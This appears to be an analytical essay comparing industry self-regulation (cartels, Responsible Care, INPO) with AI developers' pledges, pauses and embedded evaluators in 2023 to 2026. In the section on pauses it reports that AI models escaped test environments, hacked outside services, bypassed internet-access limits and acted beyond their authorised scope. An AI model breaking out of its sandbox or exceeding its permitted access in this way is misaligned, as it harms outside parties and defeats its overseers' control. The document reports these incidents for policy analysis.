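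Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed decades of research and put the average life of a cartel at about five years. Many broke up within a year, others lasted between five and ten, and some survived for decades. If every cartel had a constant one-in-five chance of collapse each year, the average life would be five years and 64 per cent would survive the first two. A new agreement's chance of surviving two years is probably lower than that, because many cartels fail early.

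Historians and courts also know of only some cartels. Those that fell apart after a month may have left no records, and others were never caught. The figures are therefore a shaky basis for estimating how long AI companies would hold back.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating ended some cartels, but newcomers attracted by the high prices did more damage, as did the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. A cartel that divides sales according to last year's market has to bargain again when demand shifts or one member builds a better factory, and that bargaining often led to price wars.

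This changes the emphasis of the theory described earlier, which concentrates on how quickly cheating is detected. An AI agreement would face a severe adjustment problem. If companies agreed to limit the computing power used to train any model, better algorithms would let them build more dangerous systems under the same limit a year later. They would then have to lower the limit, and every revision would reopen the question of who gives up most, which even perfect monitoring would not help to settle.

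In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists analysed international cartels that competition authorities had prosecuted. Cartels with a scheme for compensating members when sales departed from the plan were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to do so. Cartels already in trouble may have been more likely to retaliate, so the comparison does not prove that punishment is harmful. But it agrees with the fining experiments and with Kagel's finding on compensation.

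*Global Price Fixing* (Connor, 2001) describes how a cartel of companies making citric acid, a food additive, enforced sales quotas in the early 1990s. Members reported their sales, and at the end of the year companies that had sold more than their quota bought from companies that had sold less. Suppose the agreed price is 100 a tonne and a tonne costs 60 to make. A firm that sells ten tonnes too many gains 400. If it must then buy ten tonnes from a rival at 100 instead of making them for 60, it loses the same 400, and the rival recovers its lost profit without a price war. AI companies could adopt a similar rule, under which a developer that exceeded a limit on computing power would give up the same amount in its next run, though this would not undo a breakthrough.

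Cartels can also re-form after they break down. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, traced the American bromine industry before the First World War, in which producers went through several price wars and resumed collusion after them. Some of the price wars may have been a way to renegotiate terms. Agreements in the larger laboratory markets rarely recovered like this, perhaps because the players, unlike the managers, did not have years to repair them.

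Cartel members profit from restraint almost at once, because a price rise brings in money the same month. A developer that delays a model under a safety agreement loses money, so the five-year average for cartels probably overstates the prospects of a pause.

### What the sugar refiners did with their meetings

The most detailed evidence on how talking helps rivals keep cooperating comes from the Sugar Institute, which American cane-sugar refiners formed at the end of 1927. Its 14 members had nearly all of the country's cane-refining capacity and met weekly. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes from those meetings.

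The Institute's members agreed on uniform business practices and ended the private discounts and special terms that had let a refiner quietly undercut his rivals. Once everybody sold on the same terms, a concession was easy to notice. Prices rose as a result, even though each refiner remained free to set his own prices and output.

No rulebook could cover every case, so members used the meetings to decide how the rules applied to new kinds of contract, or to explain in advance an action that others might take for cheating. They also examined accusations of cheating. Refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated in limited ways rather than starting the all-out price war that serves as the threat in economic theory.

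In the noisy game described earlier, false alarms left companies with only 37 per cent of the gains from cooperation. If they could use such meetings to clear up nine out of ten false alarms without ever excusing a real cheat, they would keep about 85 per cent.

In Ostrom's groups, talk helped strangers settle on a plan and trust one another. Among the refiners, who knew the plan, it mostly kept misunderstandings from growing. This is probably the most useful lesson that cartels offer AI companies. A standing committee of AI companies that met every week could contain a misunderstanding if, for instance, one company's large purchase of chips alarmed the others.

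However, price cuts in sugar were easier to detect than secret AI training. A refiner who cut his price had to tell a customer, who had reason to mention it to a rival refiner to get a better offer. An AI company can train a model without telling any customer. Uniform reporting, the equivalent of the refiners' uniform terms, would therefore have to cover work inside the company, which only staff or inspectors can check. Such an agreement could also run into competition law, under which the Supreme Court ruled against the Institute's practices in 1936.

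### An industry code without penalties

Safety bodies are closer to what people want from AI companies, because their stated purpose is to protect the public. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The American trade association for chemical makers responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours that every member had to accept. In its early years no outsider verified that members followed the codes, and the association did not penalise those that failed to.

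*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. It compared the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996 with what one would expect from each factory's size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

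The token game predicts this if the industry's reputation is treated as the common fund. Companies with the worst records also have the most to gain from a respectable label. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found signs that polluters tend to join them unless members face explicit sanctions.

Later studies found mixed effects. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joined it. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside. Their companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by more than half. Both estimates depend on a statistical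 method for guessing which companies would have joined anyway, so their exact size deserves little weight.

An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms neighbours who may never trace it to its source. Members seem to have acted on the part of the code that protected them. If AI companies behaved the same way, a voluntary code would do most to prevent failures that embarrass the developer, such as a model insulting customers or leaking their data, and least to reduce risks to strangers.

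A code can also weaken the pressure to do more by succeeding as public relations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after Responsible Care began. The programme protected members' share prices from one another's accidents, so each had less reason to care how safe the others were. In the mid-2000s the association began to require independent certification, which suggests that it had come to see the original design as too weak.

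### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry built a much stronger self-regulatory body after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. By the end of that year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. Rees (1994) titled his study *Hostages of Each Other* after the companies' reasoning that the public and the regulator would judge all nuclear power by another serious accident, so each company's investment depended on the competence of the worst operator.

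Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), some on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives see them at a private meeting, so those whose plants did badly have to face colleagues who know it. A poor grade also raises the plant's insurance costs. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system with its power to shut a reactor down.

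In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made the consequences of ignoring it obvious. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

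Reactors ran with far fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO began. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, which leaves no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO and the commission also failed to stop years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid down to a thin inner lining.

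INPO may have worked because its members hardly competed. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a safer plant. Oil companies are different. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated, urged the oil industry to copy INPO but noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also warned against leaving self-regulation to the industry's lobbying association, which nevertheless set up the industry's new safety centre.

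Some evidence suggests that competition need not undermine industry self-regulation. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. But a reactor earns money only while it runs, and a safe reactor runs more of the time, whereas an AI developer that skips a month of testing can release its model a month sooner.

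The table sets the features of these cases beside those of frontier developers.

| | Cartels | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from restraint | Members, quickly | Mainly the public | Members and the public | Mainly the public |
| Who can see a breach | Rivals, through customers | Often only the company | Visiting inspectors | Often only the company |
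| Joint penalty | Price cuts or compensation | None | Insurance costs, peers, then the regulator | None |
| Who stays outside | Newcomers | Many smaller firms | No American operator | Followers and some foreign rivals |

On most of these points AI companies resemble the chemical makers, and like cartels they have trouble with newcomers. Like the nuclear operators, they are few in number and somewhat exposed to one another's disasters, since a catastrophe at one developer could bring restrictions on all. That exposure is less certain than it was for the utilities, because customers who lose faith in one AI company can switch to another the same day. A moderate accident at one company may therefore bring its rivals more customers.

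Where companies don't bear the cost of each other's accidents, a law can make them share it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator in the country must pay towards the damages, with a cap of more than $100 million per reactor. Suppose an AI developer can save $50 million by skipping a test, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a $20 billion accident. If the developer can pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, skipping the test costs it $20 million in damages on average, so it skips the test. If a similar law also made each of four rivals pay $2 billion after such an accident, the developer would still gain by skipping the test, but its rivals would lose $80 million between them on average, which is more than it saves. They would have good reason to pay for inspectors and insist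 that the developer let them in, unless they expected to gain more than that by winning its customers after the accident.

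## What AI developers have done about restraint since 2023

Since 2023, AI developers have promised governments and the public that they would hold back unsafe systems, and in 2026 some of them delayed training or releases. This is the most direct evidence on whether rival AI developers can restrain themselves, but it is harder to interpret than a laboratory result. No experimenter assigned some companies to communicate and others not to. Accidents, lawsuits and share offerings happened in the same months as the delays, and most of what outsiders know about a delay comes from the company that made it. One genuine delay proves that a company can hold back, but it takes more evidence to work out why the company did so and whether it would do so again.

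### Promises that cost little

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models for dangers before releasing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let a US government institute test their models. The institute and its British counterpart ran their first joint test on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*).

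The most specific promises were in the companies' scaling policies, which require stricter safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. Each company wrote its own policy, judged its own compliance and could amend the text. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had promised to define its fourth risk level, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it, before reaching the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

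These policies hardly tested restraint at first, because a promise to stop at a threshold requires no sacrifice while the threshold is far off. As the threshold came closer, Anthropic kept the main part of its promise, which was to adopt stricter protections, but loosened a smaller part. Players in Ostrom's experiments faced a harder test, because they could have earned more in the same round by breaking their agreements.

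### Waiting for the others

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. PC Gamer quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself against them. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that the new rule only documents a release that the old one could have stopped.

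The change looks like conditional cooperation, since players in the token game usually stop contributing when they expect to be the only ones doing so. But a company that simply wanted to go faster could have given the same reason. Anthropic's later conduct is weak evidence against that explanation, because in the autumn it delayed a model although no rival had agreed to match the delay.

In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down or pause together, Quartz reported. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted this as a call for well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, with verification. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls the proposal "a pledge that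 never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Arithmetic supports part of this complaint. If five companies decide independently and each is 80 per cent likely to join, the chance that all five join is about 33 per cent. With ten companies it is about 11 per cent. If any four of the five were enough to start the pause, the chance would be 74 per cent, but the fifth could keep developing AI. Players in the experiment on forming organisations often refused terms that let someone stay out.

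In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole field. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that everyone else does too. That could matter if several companies would slow down provided the others did, but each wrongly suspected that it was the only one. The letter is good evidence of what many staff believe but poor evidence of what their employers would give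 up, because it committed the companies to nothing.

### Pauses after accidents

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, also held back some work. The table lists the main delays that became public from August to November.

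| 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic: some training and new product features | Claude's unauthorised actions in tests | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got past limits on internet access | OpenAI |
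| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Press reports |
| November | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions. The company soon resumed smaller runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI then paused training again, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

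The summer's pauses show that a frontier developer can interrupt important training in the middle of a race, but they are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to dangers that would fall mainly on outsiders. A company whose software breaks into other people's systems has selfish reasons to stop and repair it. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Similarly, the chemical makers in the Responsible Care programme did better at preventing accidents in their own plants than at cutting pollution that harmed their neighbours.

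Some of the burden will outlast the pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On a fixed budget, OpenAI could do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2).

It is hard to tell whether one company's pause encouraged the other's. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. About two weeks later it disclosed a partial pause of its own. This looks like matching, but Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with, and it had been moving product engineers to security work since April, according to a September report by Fortune (2026). The companies may not have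 announced their pauses in the order they decided on them.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Racing drivers can slow without losing their place because officials penalise anyone who overtakes. Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), wrote of the companies that "neither is stopping".

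### An offer and a partial match

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that researchers can now learn enough from current models for an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

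OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also backed the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

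Altman's reply is the clearest case of conditional cooperation in the companies' record, since one company made a promise and a rival matched it within a day. Amodei later described how good conduct can also spread through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This gives a developer a reason to go first that is missing from the token game. The evidence is Amodei's account of his own company, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

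OpenAI's November terms later showed that it had offered its evaluators less than Anthropic had. Small shortfalls add up if each company matches what it last saw. If players in a public-goods game each start by contributing 20 tokens, and in each later round contribute nine-tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, they will be contributing about 7 tokens each after ten rounds, without anyone openly defecting.

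### The White House accord and the autumn releases

On 29 September Nvidia and five leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes the internal controls and outside auditing described earlier. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that month that Trump called it "morally binding". Ostrom's experiments give some reason to take unenforced promises seriously, but her players agreed on how many tokens each would contribute and could see the total after every round. The accord doesn't limit the speed or capability of anyone's models, so a signatory could honour it in full without showing restraint in the sense used here.

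Developers continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amazon introduced a model called Ergo and published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so that anyone can run it.

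Chinese developers took no part in the American companies' exchange of promises. DeepSeek unveiled an experimental model three days after OpenAI announced its August pause, as Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*. In September, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, Xiaomi expanded the kind of training that OpenAI had halted for two weeks in the summer. This shows that a pause by one American developer was not enough to slow them, but not that they would refuse a joint limit, since nobody had offered them one with specific terms.

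On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. It also learned of three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic did not break its September promise, which covered evaluators, and it had never offered to slow down alone. But the episode is a good test of whether talk alone slows development, and in the first weeks it apparently did not.

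AI developers have so far mostly agreed that someone should make a plan for restraint. Talk helped in the commons games largely because players used it to agree on a specific plan.

### Inspectors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, with much the same access as its staff, and reports on what the company does. The arrangement is a remedy for imperfect monitoring. A rival needs only a believable answer to a narrow question, such as whether a training run began before an agreed date. A trusted third party can give that answer without revealing anything else, including source code that the developer would never let a rival read. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

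Slow reports could still be useful. METR's study of Anthropic's pace covered work from 12 August and came out 12 weeks later. By the rule of thumb from the two-company game, companies that expected the race to last a year could tolerate a lag of about eight months. A 12-week delay is well within that limit, although the companies would need to trust each other more than if they saw breaches immediately.

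What evaluators may see and publish is a greater difficulty. The table compares three arrangements, using *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times), *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (CNA) and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News).

| | OpenAI pilot, July to August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
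|---|---|---|---|
| People | One each from METR and Redwood Research | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Limits | Company devices that never left the premises | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
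| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | No company veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the evidence |

Outside evaluators' access has grown since the summer. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what Amodei promised, although Reuters reported, in the story CNA carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. This does not necessarily make the evaluators reluctant to criticize them. In May, for example, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

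OpenAI's arrangement is further from Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessor organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

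Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme does not meet Altman's commitment.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for the conclusions of its November study, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His concern is reasonable and applies to any inspection of companies in a race, because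 the facts that would prove a company is holding back can also help its rivals catch up.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Six people could probably check a single date or the size of a training run, but evaluators have had to take on much wider questions, partly because the companies have not yet agreed on anything so simple.

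### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

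Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it looks smaller next to his company's own acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of the year and worked at twice its old rate for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. At 1.3 times the old rate, the bottom of METR's range, it would make as much as it used to make in 60. The actual loss is less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

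Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The aim is to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The three unreleased models that METR described finished training roughly five or six weeks apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait covers about a third of the time between models, and a 60-to-90-day wait would last until at least one successor had finished training.

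Of all the delays in 2026, Anthropic's best fits the laboratory meaning of restraint, since no accident forced it and no rival had agreed to match it. But it may also have saved the company money. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a report in a Hungarian business daily, points out that only 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying use. The other 73 per cent, which included training, research and free users, came to about $250 million a week. Cutting all of it for six weeks would save $1.5 billion, though the true saving must be far lower, since free users still need serving and the company may have paid for the computers already. If the delay paid for itself, Anthropic faced no social dilemma over it.

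In its own statement the same day, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is close to what the theory of hidden defection predicts. A company that can't see its rivals' conduct can still make short pauses that protect it, but it has little reason to make long ones. OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with companies passing each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

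It proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity depends on the text, so companies would all have to use the same passages and keep them out of their training data. Evaluators would also have to check whether a developer had submitted a weaker version of its model to stay under a limit.

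OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, although it considers the data competitively sensitive. This was a small public sacrifice, so it is better evidence of the company's intent than the accompanying statement. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, a race can become more dangerous when developers know how close their rivals are. The figures would help restraint once the companies had a limit to measure against.

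### What competition law allows

In laboratory experiments, communication had its strongest effects when people discussed together what each would do. Competition law makes such discussions risky for rival companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement among competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal without asking whether it had benefits. A joint promise by five developers not to train any model above a certain size until July could look like such an agreement.

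A safety motive is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that anyone seeking an exception for an industry should ask Congress.

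Companies still have lawful ways to cooperate. Each may pause on its own and announce it, and together they may lobby for a law or set safety standards through a fair and open process. This may help explain why developers do much of their talking about restraint in essays, open letters and appeals to government.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. The two views are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, while a joint limit on the pace of training would require one.

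An exemption could take several forms. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, which gives some reassurance but does not change the law. Congress could protect discussions that officials supervise, as the Defense Production Act did for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could also set the limits itself, as Amodei now proposes, and the companies would then need no agreement with one another.

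European law has more room for such agreements in principle. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the electricity savings outweighed the loss of choice. But the exemption is for agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, so a pact to slow progress would be hard to fit under it.

Any antitrust exemption would need to be narrow. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to train models could also discuss prices, and customers would have little way of finding out.

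### Sceptics and the companies' replies

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The same doubt applies to the 14-day rule, since Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and safety research. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and suggests that an evaluator could judge where that line falls, but according to the blog he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the new model.

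There is some outside check on the delay. Anthropic had told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even the blogger believes that the company delayed something. He finds the timing suspicious, because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later the delay it had described to investors as a risk became a sign of leadership. He concedes that he can't prove anyone planned it.

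The other main criticism is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes rules to suit its established companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules only large companies can afford would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. Testing, evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait are manageable for Anthropic, which had just raised about $81 billion by selling shares, but would be much harder for a company trying to catch up. Anthropic had also promoted a draft bill in October that allowed the government to halt a model only through a court and only over an imminent risk of very large harm. The bill would have overridden some state laws. After the text leaked, one of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the language on state laws.

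In the reply thezvi quotes, Amodei says that federal rules should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply. His proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt.

The charge of capture is therefore partly right. A follower could catch up without the extra costs, then face them just as it became a serious rival. Equal waiting periods, like equal pauses, would also favor whoever leads. But a limit on using AI to build AI would be hardest on the developer that relies on it most, and METR estimates that Anthropic gets most of its recent acceleration that way.

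Rules that companies want for selfish reasons are not necessarily bad, since companies in a race may want them because each expects to be worse off without them. But a selfish motive is a reason to look closely at the terms. Players in laboratory experiments also tended to vote for penalties too weak to deter cheating, and the leaked bill is better evidence about that danger than the essay. A law that companies wanted only for protection from competition would put fixed costs on newcomers and few limits on the leaders, whereas one that also served the public would let regulators stop a leader's training run even if the leader was satisfied with its own safeguards. Amodei's November proposals include that power.
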